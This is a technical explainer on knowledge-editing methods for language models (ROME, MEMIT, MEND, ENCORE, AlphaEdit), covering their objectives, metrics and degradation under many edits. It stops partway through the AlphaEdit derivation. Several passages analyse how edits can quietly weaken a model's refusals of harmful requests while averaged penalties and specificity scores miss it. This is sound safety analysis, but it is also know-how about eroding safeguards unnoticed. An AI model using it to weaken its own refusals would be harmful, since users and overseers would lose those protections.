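# Constrained knowledge editing: changing a language model's facts without changing its other behavior

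## What a knowledge edit changes and what it should leave alone

Knowledge editing techniques change one chosen fact in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and in learning to do this it also picks up many facts, such as who runs Apple and where the Space Needle stands. Some of these are wrong from the start, and others go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of them is prohibitively expensive. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues the training on a few new examples, is cheaper but tends to change other facts too. Knowledge editing algorithms make a narrower change. Most of them can easily get the model to produce the new answer, but it is harder to ensure that the rest of the model's behavior stays the same, and harder to measure whether it has.

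### One edit, followed through

A knowledge edit is a targeted change that makes a model give a new answer about one fact. Researchers usually write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$, and the edit replaces $o$ with a new object $o^*$. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. The new fact is deliberately false so that the model is unlikely to have learned it already. If the model gives it after the edit, the edit must be the reason.

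| Input | What should happen after the edit |
|---|---|
| The edited prompt: "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | The answer becomes baseball |
| A paraphrase: "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | The answer becomes baseball |
| A neighboring fact: "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | The answer stays basketball |
| An unrelated question: "What continent is Mount Whillans on?" | The answer stays what it was, right or wrong |
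| A harmful request: help with building a bomb | The model still refuses, if it refused before |

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines an edit's scope as the set of inputs whose correct answer changes because of the edit. The scope includes more than paraphrases of the edited fact. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, the scope includes "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and a true-or-false question about Theresa May, even though neither answer is "Boris Johnson". The correct scope can also be unknown or ambiguous, as the paper acknowledges. For example, if an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, it is unclear whether the model should still credit him with championships for the Chicago Bulls, a basketball team. The paper resolves such cases with a dataset of examples inside and outside the scope. The harmful request is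 outside the scope under any interpretation.

### Feed-forward layers as a lookup memory

An editor that works on the model's weights needs some account of where the fact is. Language models of this kind are transformers, stacks of layers in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part processes each position on its own. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward part has the form of a lookup table:

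$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

Here $x$ is a vector that represents the text so far, $K$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $f$ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $K$ detects a pattern, and its product with $x$ is large when the text fits that pattern. The matching row of $V$ pushes the prediction toward certain next words. The layer adds up the rows of $V$, each weighted by the number that the matching row of $K$ produced.

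Geva and colleagues tested whether the rows of $K$ detect recognizable patterns. They drew 160 rows at random from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 training snippets that activated each row most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every row, from texts ending in the word "substitutes" to texts about television shows. This does not show that each fact has its own row. A typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of the 4,096 rows in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single row. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the lookup memory as one interpretation of the layer.

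Most editors that change weights use a coarser version from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which treats only the second matrix, $W$, as the memory. The key $k$ is the entire vector that enters $W$, and the value $v = Wk$ is the vector that comes out. For the Jordan edit, the key encodes "Michael Jordan" and the value encodes what the model then retrieves about him.

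The evidence for looking in the middle feed-forward layers comes from an experiment called causal tracing. Researchers added random noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, so that the model lost the answer, and then restored parts of its original internal state to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring attention outputs at the same position raised it by only 1.6 points.

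### The ROME and MEMIT formulas

Meng and colleagues built Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this picture. ROME computes a key $k_*$ for the subject by averaging over several texts that end in "Michael Jordan". It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model continue with "baseball" when substituted for the layer's output. During the search, a penalty limits how far the model's next-word probabilities for the prompt "Michael Jordan is a" move from the original ones, as measured by KL divergence. Without a restraint like this, an edit can change what kind of thing the subject is. For example, after a constrained fine-tuning edit changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, the model described the island as a university campus.

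What remains is to write the pair into $W$ while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K_0-V_0\|\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat W k_*=v_*$$

$\hat W$ is the edited matrix. The columns of $K_0$ are keys from the preserved set, the sample of text whose outputs should stay as they are, and $V_0$ holds the values for those keys. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad C=K_0K_0^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

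$C$ records which directions are common among the preserved keys. $\Lambda$ is the difference between the wanted value and the current one, rescaled so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$ exactly. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one.

The same formula gives the edit's side effects. For any other key $k$, such as Kobe Bryant's, the added matrix changes the layer's output by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$. If $k$ is in the preserved set, this unwanted change is leakage, and it vanishes only when that number is zero. Similar subjects tend to have similar keys, so we would expect the worst leakage among the neighbors of an edited fact.

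ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, the editor in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands at once, and it does so by giving up the exact constraint. Stack the keys of all the new facts into a matrix $K_1$ and the values they should retrieve into $V_1$. MEMIT looks for the weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|^2$$

The left-hand term is the error on the new facts, and the right-hand term, the preservation term, is the error on everything in the preserved set. On the assumption that the unedited $W$ already fits the old pairs, the solution is

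$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},\qquad R=V_1-WK_1$$

with $C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$, an average over sampled keys multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old outputs count against the new facts, and 15,000 is a typical choice. When Meng and colleagues raised it, neighboring facts survived better, while success on the edited prompts and their paraphrases fell.

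*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as sharing one objective, to preserve existing knowledge while memorizing new facts. ROME memorizes through an equality constraint and MEMIT through least squares. Some later accounts omit the preservation half. For example, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), a replication of a more recent editor, gives both formulas without $C$ and concludes that neither method explicitly protects other knowledge. The original derivations do include that protection, but it is soft and covers only what the preserved set covers. Both editors estimate the key statistics from about 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, which contains almost nothing that resembles an assistant declining a user's dangerous request.

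### Scoring an edit

The standard scores usually take the form used with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues compiled to test ROME. Let $o^c$ be the true object (basketball) and $o^*$ the new one (baseball).

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives $o^*$ a higher probability than $o^c$ on the edited prompt.
- Generalization applies the same test to paraphrases.
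- Specificity is the share of prompts about neighboring subjects on which $o^c$ still has the higher probability.

Many papers use the terms "reliability" for efficacy and "locality" for specificity. A combined score takes the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. A separate fluency measure drops when the model repeats itself ("baseball baseball baseball").

One CounterFact record changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. The record includes two paraphrases, one of which puts an irrelevant sentence before the question, and prompts about neighbors, which are other linebackers such as Clay Matthews Jr. Neighbors always share the edited subject's true object (here, linebacker). For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbors might be the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.

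ZsRE, the other common dataset, began as a question-answering task. Its edits insert correct answers, and each record has a paraphrase and one unrelated question. An answer counts only if it is the model's top prediction. The unrelated question comes from a random other record, so the test can miss damage. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered specificity only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent on ZsRE, but from 78.1 to 40.4 percent on CounterFact's neighbors. Meng and colleagues concluded that the ZsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage.

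CounterFact's score compares only two candidate answers, so a model whose preferences have become random should score near 50 percent, not near zero. ROME scored about 50 on all three measures after 10,000 edits to GPT-J. An editor that does nothing keeps the unedited model's specificity. MEND, which uses a second network to predict weight changes, scored 83.0 on specificity after the same 10,000 edits, close to the original 83.5, because its edits had failed and left the model almost unchanged.

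An edit can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions about the edited subject, such as where Jordan was born. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) tested such questions in addition to neighbor questions. SERAC, an editor that stores its edits separately and leaves the weights alone, preserved the original behavior on 89.3 percent of neighbor questions but on only 33.1 percent of unrelated questions about the edited subject.

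Dispositions are even further from what specificity measures. A disposition is a general tendency in how a model behaves, such as refusing harmful requests or treating groups of people alike. Unlike a single fact, it has no subject or object to look up, and it can affect responses to inputs that share no words. A model could answer every specificity question correctly and still explain how to build a bomb. A perfect specificity score is therefore no evidence either way about refusals or bias, and researchers have to test for these separately, for example with XSTest for refusals or ToxiGen for toxic language about groups.

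The line between facts and dispositions is not sharp. Mitchell and colleagues also tried edits like "Topic: vaccines, Sentiment: positive". After this edit, a small dialogue model that had called vaccines dangerous produced cheerful sentences in the voice of a parent vaccinating their kids. The edit changed an attitude rather than a fact, though the attitude still concerned a single topic.

### One edit and many

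Early evaluations mostly tested one edit at a time, restoring the original weights after scoring the model. Batch editing methods such as MEMIT edit many facts jointly. In sequential editing, each new edit is applied to the already edited model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, write this as $M_t = E(M_{t-1}, S_t)$, where $M_t$ is the model after step $t$, $E$ is the editor and $S_t$ is the set of facts edited at that step, either one fact or a batch. Sequential editing is the closest of the three to practical use, because corrections arrive over time.

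Small side effects can add up over many edits. After $t$ edits, the output for an untouched key has moved by the sum of $t$ small terms. This sum grows roughly with the square root of $t$ if the terms point in random directions and partly cancel, but in proportion to $t$ if they point in similar directions. Later edits don't correct the drift, because each step starts from the current weights and the preservation term protects the model's current outputs, including any earlier drift. Facts from earlier edits get no special protection unless the editor adds their keys to the objective. *KLOD* (2026) describes a similar build-up in the model's output probabilities. An edit by fine-tuning also shifts the probabilities of words other than the new answer, and over many edits these shifts may accumulate until they damage neighboring facts.

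*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that specificity declined continuously, while the model also lost facts from earlier edits. When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single MEMIT batch, specificity fell from 83.5 to 73.7. In *AlphaEdit* (2024), Fang, Jiang and colleagues applied only 2,000 edits to the same model sequentially, and specificity with MEMIT fell to 63.6. On the newer LLaMA3 8B, it fell from 89.5 to 51.6, about the score that random preferences would give. After 10,000 sequential single edits, Li and colleagues' models produced empty strings or random characters whatever the input.

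Later work has not solved the problem. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every weight editor it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually got worse, though at different points. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports a gap between batch and sequential editing on CounterFact and examines whether that gap is inevitable.

### Where a constraint can act

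To reduce side effects, a designer can add a constraint to the training loss, limit the size or direction of the weight change, or restrict the inputs to which the edit applies. A constraint in the loss penalizes changes to other outputs, as MEMIT's preservation term and ROME's KL penalty do. Meng and colleagues tested a limit on size by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL while keeping each weight within 0.0005 of its old value. Compared with plain fine-tuning, this raised specificity from 40.4 to 70.3 percent but lowered generalization from 87.9 to 48.7 percent, so the model often gave the new answer only to the wording it had seen.

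A weight change $\Delta$ that is orthogonal to a key leaves the output for that key unchanged, however large the change is. AlphaEdit uses null-space projection to restrict $\Delta$ to directions orthogonal to the preserved keys, so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$, at least approximately.

Parameter-preserving editors such as SERAC and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits in a memory or an added module. Inputs that the editor classifies as out of scope go to the original model, whose refusals are intact, so the protection depends on how accurately the editor classifies inputs. SERAC probably scores low on unrelated questions about the edited subject because its classifier learned to rely too heavily on the subject's name.

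## Limiting an edit with penalties on outputs and weights

The most direct way to keep a model's other answers unchanged is to measure how much they change during an edit and add that amount to the loss. This requires a set of reference prompts, and the protection depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Limiting how much the weights change takes less work because it requires no prompts, but a small change in the weights can still produce a large change in the model's answers.

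### KL penalties and their reference prompts

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, that takes a requested correction and outputs a change to the model's weights. They posed its training as a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{\hat x\in P^x} L(\theta';\hat x,a)\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{x'\in O^x}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x')\big)\le m$$

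Here $\phi$ stands for KnowledgeEditor's parameters, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model's weights before and after the edit. The loss $L$ is low when the edited model gives the new answer $a$ to the edited question and its paraphrases, $P^x$. The constraint sums the KL divergence between the model's answer distributions before and after the edit over $O^x$, a set of other inputs, and the total must not exceed the margin $m$.

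The other inputs came from the same dataset as the edits. The fact-checking model used claims from FEVER, a dataset of statements to label true or false, and the question-answering model used other ZsRE questions. De Cao and colleagues sampled from these inputs at each training step because going through all of them would have been too slow. They replaced the hard cap with a penalty because the exact problem is intractable. They also tightened the margin gradually, since starting with a very tight margin risks leaving no weight change that satisfies it. Whenever KnowledgeEditor succeeded on more than 90 percent of its validation edits, they multiplied $m$ by 0.8, until it reached a small chosen value.

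To test whether the constraint on KL divergence was what preserved the model's other predictions, De Cao and colleagues trained the same editor with a limit on the size of the weight change instead. On fact-checking, the two versions made the requested change about equally often, in 98.8 percent of cases with the KL constraint and 99.1 percent with the size limit. But the KL version left 98.1 percent of the model's other predictions unchanged, compared with 45.1 percent for the size-limited version. The gap on question answering was similar (98.7 against 46.7 percent).

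Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, used a similar penalty in MEND and applied it to models of up to 11 billion parameters. MEND's network receives the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would compute for one correction and transforms it into a more targeted weight change. It learns to do so by minimizing

$$c_e\,\big[-\log p_{\theta'}(y'_e\mid x'_e)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x_{\mathrm{loc}})\big)$$

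The first term, weighted by $c_e$ (0.1 in every experiment), rewards the new answer $y'_e$ on a rewording $x'_e$ of the edited input. The second term is the locality loss. Its input $x_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is drawn at random, independently of the edit, so it is very probably unrelated to the edited fact. This input was another question for question-answering models and, for GPT-J, a passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that resembles the model's training data.

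A randomly drawn reference set seldom includes questions closely related to an edit. In one of the paper's examples, an edit to a small question-answering model changed the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the model then also named him as the vice president. Its earlier answer about the vice president was wrong too, so an accuracy test would show no damage. A KL penalty would have penalized the change, but only if the reference set included the question about the vice president.

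When ROME edits a fact about Michael Jordan, its KL penalty applies only to the prompt "Michael Jordan is a". ROME protects facts about other subjects, such as Kobe Bryant, only through the key statistics in its later weight update.

KnowledgeEditor and MEND use the penalty only while training the editor. When a user requests an edit, the editor produces the weight change without measuring how much the edit changes the model's other answers. Because of the penalty in training, edits typically change those answers little, but an unusual edit may change them more.

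Newer editors still use penalties on outputs. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) describes an editor that replaces the model's internal representation of an entity at one layer. The network that supplies the replacement is trained with a KL loss that penalizes changes to the model's outputs on unrelated inputs.

| Editor | When the penalty applies | Prompts on which it computes the divergence |
|---|---|---|
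| KnowledgeEditor | While training the editor | Other claims or questions from the editing dataset |
| MEND | While training the editor | Random questions, claims or passages of text |
| ROME | During each edit | One prompt, "[subject] is a" |
| Latent Knowledge Scalpel | While training the editor | Unrelated inputs |

### What a KL penalty costs in edit success

Mitchell and colleagues also added the locality loss to plain fine-tuning, so the penalty applied during the edit itself. They scored edit success as accuracy on the edited input and its rewordings, and damage as the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

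| Editor | GPT-Neo (2.7B): edit success | GPT-Neo: perplexity rise | GPT-J (6B): edit success | GPT-J: perplexity rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.195 | 0.80 | 0.125 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.026 | 0.36 | 0.109 |
| MEND | 0.81 | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.031 |

On GPT-Neo, the penalty removed most of the damage with a moderate loss of edit success. On GPT-J, it eliminated more than half of the successful edits but reduced the damage by only about an eighth. Part of the loss may come from the limit of 100 training steps, which a penalized edit could reach before it succeeds. On an 11-billion-parameter question-answering model, the penalty made little difference. Edit success was 0.87 without it and 0.85 with it, with almost no measured damage in either case.

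MEND used the same locality loss in training and still beat plain fine-tuning on both measures, so penalizing divergence does not by itself prevent successful edits. MEND probably did better because it learned from many practice edits which weight changes keep the divergence low, while fine-tuning started the search for such a change from scratch for every fact.

### What a small average can conceal

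The optimizer usually receives this kind of penalty as a single number, averaged or summed over the reference prompts, which is a serious weakness for preserving dispositions.

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.95 before an edit and 0.80 after it. If we count only two outcomes, refusing and complying, the KL divergence on that prompt is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.80}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.20}\approx 0.094\ \text{nats}$$

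(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) Suppose the reference set has 1,000 prompts, 10 of them are harmful requests like this one, and the model's behavior on the other 990 does not change. The average divergence is then $10\times 0.094/1000$, or about 0.0009 nats.

An edit that lowered a probability from 0.95 to 0.94 on every one of the 1,000 prompts would produce almost the same average penalty, and few users would notice it. The edit that weakens refusals on ten prompts makes the model comply with harmful requests in 20 percent of attempts instead of 5. Because the two penalties are nearly equal, they do not steer the optimizer toward the harmless edit. Even if the probability of refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.05 on all ten prompts, the average penalty would be only about 0.027.

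Averaging the penalty over the words of a longer answer can weaken the signal further, because whether a model refuses often depends on its first few words. If the whole shift happens at the first word of a 50-word answer, the 0.094 on that prompt becomes about 0.002.

Averaging the harmful prompts separately would keep the other prompts from diluting the result, since the harmful prompts' own average is 0.094, a hundred times the overall figure. A designer could cap that average or give those prompts more weight. But this works only for dispositions the designer thought to include. A cap on the average for harmful prompts wouldn't detect a model that had started to refuse harmless requests or treat two groups of people differently.

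KL divergence is at least more sensitive than the accuracy scores that editing papers usually report next to it. A score based on the model's most likely response would not reflect the fall in refusal probability from 0.95 to 0.80, because refusal is still the more likely response. De Cao and colleagues made the same observation about their fact-checking model, whose probabilities could shift substantially without changing a label. They considered these shifts important because some applications use the probabilities as well as the labels.

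### Bounding the size of the weight change

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, began with the constraint they would have liked to enforce, that the average loss on all unmodified facts should rise by no more than a small amount. Checking this during training was too expensive. They substituted a bound on the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{x\in D_M}L(x;\theta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\delta$$

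$D_M$ contains the texts that state the new facts, $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, and $\delta$ is the maximum allowed distance from them. The reason for this limit was that the loss is continuous, so weights close to the old ones should give a loss close to the old one. The most stable version used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the largest change to any single weight. The optimizer takes an ordinary training step and then moves any weight outside its allowed range to the nearest edge of that range.

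Zhu and colleagues trained BERT-Base, a 110-million-parameter model, until it correctly answered 50.5 percent of questions about 34,039 facts. Then they changed 32 of the facts by fine-tuning only the last of the model's 12 layers. Without a bound on the weight changes, the model learned 82.5 percent of the new facts, but its accuracy on the unmodified ones fell to 1.1 percent. With a bound, it learned 77.8 percent and kept an accuracy of 43.4 percent on the rest. The advantage shrank with more edits. With 512 modified facts, the best reported compromise was about 73 percent accuracy on the new facts and 21 percent on the unmodified ones.

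In the 32-fact experiment, also mixing unmodified facts into the training batches raised accuracy on those facts to 46.5 percent but lowered accuracy on the modified facts to 74.3 percent, so the average of the two barely changed. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some forgetting is unavoidable when the bound is the same for every weight.

De Cao and colleagues object that a bound on weights ignores how the weights determine the output. A calculation for a single layer supports this objection. Even if each entry of a weight matrix can change by at most 0.0005, one coordinate of the layer's output can change by up to 0.0005 times the sum of the absolute values of the key's entries. For a key with 4,096 entries of size 1, that is about 2. The small changes add up like this or cancel depending on the direction of the weight change, which the bound does not restrict.

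Limiting the size of the weight change can still protect other predictions. The size-limited KnowledgeEditor that disturbed more than half of them was a trained editor and used a different norm from Zhu's method. When De Cao and colleagues tested Zhu's method on question answering, it preserved 95.6 percent of other predictions, compared with 67.6 percent for unbounded fine-tuning of the same layers, but edit success fell from 100 to 80.7 percent. KnowledgeEditor with the KL constraint did better than Zhu's method on both measures, preserving 98.7 percent of other predictions with an edit success rate of 94.7 percent.

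Unlike any KL penalty, a weight bound limits the edit's effect on every input, though only loosely. It therefore covers harmful requests that nobody thought to include in a reference set.

### RECT and PRUNE

Some methods let an editor compute its weight change as usual and then reduce it. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* after testing four editors on eight tasks unrelated to the edits, such as arithmetic word problems, summarization and sentiment analysis. Scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. In the worst case, a single edit with an editor called KN altered less than 1 percent of the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 but reduced its scores to nearly zero on every task. They concluded that editors change the weights too much and overfit to the new facts.

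Their remedy, RECT, compares each entry of the weight change with the original weight at that position. It keeps the top $k$ percent of entries by relative change at their full values and sets the rest to zero. Gu and colleagues report that this substantially reduces the side effects while retaining over 94 percent of editing performance. Some loss is expected because ROME and MEMIT choose all the entries jointly so that the edited key retrieves the intended value, and the key no longer retrieves exactly that value once most of them are set to zero. A large relative change also does not mean that an entry is important to the edit, since a weight close to zero can change by a large proportion with hardly any effect.

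PRUNE limits the largest singular values of the weight change. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. If the largest is $\sigma_{\max}$, the edit changes the output for a key $k$ by at most $\sigma_{\max}\|k\|$, so lowering $\sigma_{\max}$ reduces the largest possible disturbance. RECT doesn't guarantee such a limit, but it leaves many weights unchanged.

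Fang and colleagues compared both methods with plain MEMIT on LLaMA3 8B after 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635.2 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437.4 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 526.6 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 | 64.8 | 49.8 | 418.0 |

RECT scored about ten points higher than MEMIT on specificity, with no loss of efficacy. PRUNE scored slightly higher than MEMIT on efficacy but slightly lower on specificity and fluency. But RECT's specificity was still 28 points below the unedited model's, and PRUNE's was no better than chance.

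PRUNE also trailed on GPT-J, where its specificity was 53.9, against 63.6 for MEMIT and 72.2 for RECT. RECT generalized less well than MEMIT there, though, scoring 86.6 against 95.5. On ZsRE with LLaMA3, RECT raised efficacy from 34.6 to 86.1, a far larger gain than any it made in specificity on CounterFact.

Judging by that last figure, constraints don't always reduce edit success. For a single edit, preserving the model's other behavior does make the edit less likely to succeed. But over thousands of edits, an unconstrained editor damages the model until it can no longer learn new facts or retain earlier ones, so a constraint that slows the damage can also raise edit success.

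RECT and PRUNE only delay that damage. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) edited facts into LLaMA3-8B-Instruct one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. After 300 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 84.0 percent for RECT and 88.0 percent for PRUNE. After 5,000, both scored zero on efficacy, generalization and specificity. MEMIT's efficacy was still 87.1 percent after 5,000 edits, but the comparison is uneven because Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT an extra term that protects the keys of earlier edits and ran RECT and PRUNE without one. The failure may therefore come more from the missing term than from the way RECT and PRUNE shrink the update.

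### Early stopping and a norm penalty

ROME and MEMIT first find the value $v_*$ by gradient search, then compute the weight change with an exact formula. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) add a limit to each stage and call the combination ENCORE.

ENCORE restrains the search to reduce overconfidence. When an unedited LLaMA3 8B recalls a fact correctly, it gives the answer an average probability of 0.49. After a MEMIT edit, the average for the new answer was 0.77, and with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches, it was 0.99. Without the restraint, the search keeps raising this probability long after the answer has become the model's first choice. ENCORE stops the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable next word in all the contexts used. For MEMIT, this lowered the average probability to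 0.41, close to the unedited model's level, and cut the time per edit by 61 percent.

For the second stage, ENCORE adds a penalty on the size of the weight change $\Delta$ to MEMIT's objective:

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1-V_1\|^2+\lambda_p\|\Delta K_0\|^2+\lambda_n\|\Delta\|_F^2$$

The first two terms are MEMIT's error on the new facts and its preservation term. In the third, $\|\Delta\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$. The problem still has an exact solution, and the only difference from MEMIT's is the term $\lambda_n I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix:

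$$\Delta=(V_1-WK_1)K_1^{\top}\big(\lambda_pK_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}+\lambda_nI\big)^{-1}$$

The added norm penalty has the same effect as adding one artificial key for every coordinate, all of the same length, to the preserved set. MEMIT's own term protects each direction in proportion to how often the keys of the preserved text use it, so a direction the text never uses gets no protection from that term. The norm penalty protects every direction at least a little. If harmful requests produce keys unlike those of Wikipedia text, the norm penalty is the part of the objective that would restrain changes to the outputs for those keys, though only weakly.

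Gupta and colleagues tested the two restraints separately and together, applying 10,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3 8B in batches of 100:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373.5 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 560.8 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367.5 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 523.6 |

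The norm penalty accounts for most of the gain in edit success, but on its own it leaves fluency as low as plain MEMIT does. Adding early stopping restores fluency. The norm penalty also limits growth in the norms of the edited matrices, which reached more than ten times their original values under plain MEMIT.

The "without degradation" in the paper's title refers to six general tests, including grammar judgments and MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The ENCORE model kept roughly its original scores on these tests through all 10,000 edits, which is a real advance over earlier editors. However, its specificity, which measures accuracy on the neighbors of edited facts, ended at 60.1, whereas Fang and colleagues measured 89.5 for the unedited LLaMA3 8B. On Llama-2-7B, ENCORE's specificity was about the same as plain MEMIT's (60.4 against 61.0). A model can evidently do well on general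 tests even after its answers about neighboring facts have changed. Gupta and colleagues also note that the norm penalty helps EMMET and AlphaEdit much less than it helps MEMIT.

### Choosing the strength and the prompts

The usable range of penalty strengths can be narrow. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of BetaEdit's preservation penalty from 0 to 10,000 in tests of 5,000 sequential edits. At 0 and 10, efficacy and specificity both collapsed to near zero. At 10,000, specificity stayed high but many edits failed. Strengthening the penalty is also not always a good way to limit accumulating damage. When they doubled the preservation weight in MEMIT from 15,000 to 30,000, the model's weights drifted somewhat less, but editing performance suffered.

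Researchers generally decide how strongly to limit an edit by testing the model on facts. Zhu and colleagues picked the $\delta$ that gave the model the highest average of its accuracy on modified facts and its accuracy on unmodified facts. De Cao and colleagues tuned their runs of the same method by the sum of edit success and the share of other predictions that stayed the same. Neither rule takes refusals into account, though the chosen strength may still preserve them.

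The reference prompts have the same gap. KnowledgeEditor, MEND and ROME compute their divergences on claims, questions, general text or a prompt about the edited subject, but not on harmful requests or fairness tests. The models in the KnowledgeEditor and MEND experiments were fact-checkers, question-answerers and plain text predictors, so they had no trained refusals that an edit could damage. ENCORE and BetaEdit are much more recent but still describe what they preserve as the model's existing knowledge.

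MEND's locality loss can be computed on any prompt that the original model can answer. A designer could record the original model's responses to harmful requests, to harmless requests that resemble them, and to pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and then cap the divergence on each set separately. It is unclear how much these caps would reduce edit success. The reduction might be small, since refusals have little to do with edited facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played. But in the GPT-J experiment, the penalty on web text reduced the number of successful edits from fine-tuning by more than half, even though that text also had little to do with the edits.

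## Projecting an edit away from preserved knowledge

An editor that penalizes changes to a model's other behavior requires someone to choose how much that behavior counts against the new fact. AlphaEdit is designed to avoid that choice. A layer's weight matrix accepts inputs in thousands of directions, some of which ordinary text barely uses. If an editor writes a new fact only into the unused directions, the layer's output on ordinary text stays the same, however large the change is.

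The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. NUS Computing's *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects* stresses that the fix is simple and may take only one line of code. That line multiplies the weight change by a matrix $P$, and most of the method consists of finding $P$.

### Finding the unused directions

The requirement is $\Delta K_0=0$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the preserved keys. If it holds, the edited matrix retrieves the old values for all of them:

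$$(W+\Delta)K_0=WK_0=V_0$$

Fang and colleagues use about 100,000 subject-relation-object triples from Wikipedia to represent what the model already knows. They run these through the model and record the keys that enter $W$ at the layer they will edit. In LLaMA3 8B a key has 14,336 entries, so $K_0$ has 14,336 rows and about 100,000 columns. $K_0K_0^{\top}$ is easier to work with because it has 14,336 rows and columns however many keys are used.

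This substitution is exact because $\Delta K_0=0$ and $\Delta K_0K_0^{\top}=0$ are equivalent. If $\Delta K_0=0$, then $\Delta K_0K_0^{\top}=0$. Conversely, if $\Delta K_0K_0^{\top}=0$, multiplying on the right by $\Delta^{\top}$ gives $(\Delta K_0)(\Delta K_0)^{\top}=0$. The diagonal entries of this product are the squared lengths of the rows of $\Delta K_0$, so every row must be zero.

The next step is to decompose the matrix:

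$$K_0K_0^{\top}=U\Sigma U^{\top}$$

The columns of $U$ are eigenvectors, which here are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix that holds one eigenvalue for each of them. The eigenvalue of direction $u_i$ has a simple meaning in this case, because it equals

$$\sigma_i=\sum_j (u_i^{\top}k_j)^2$$

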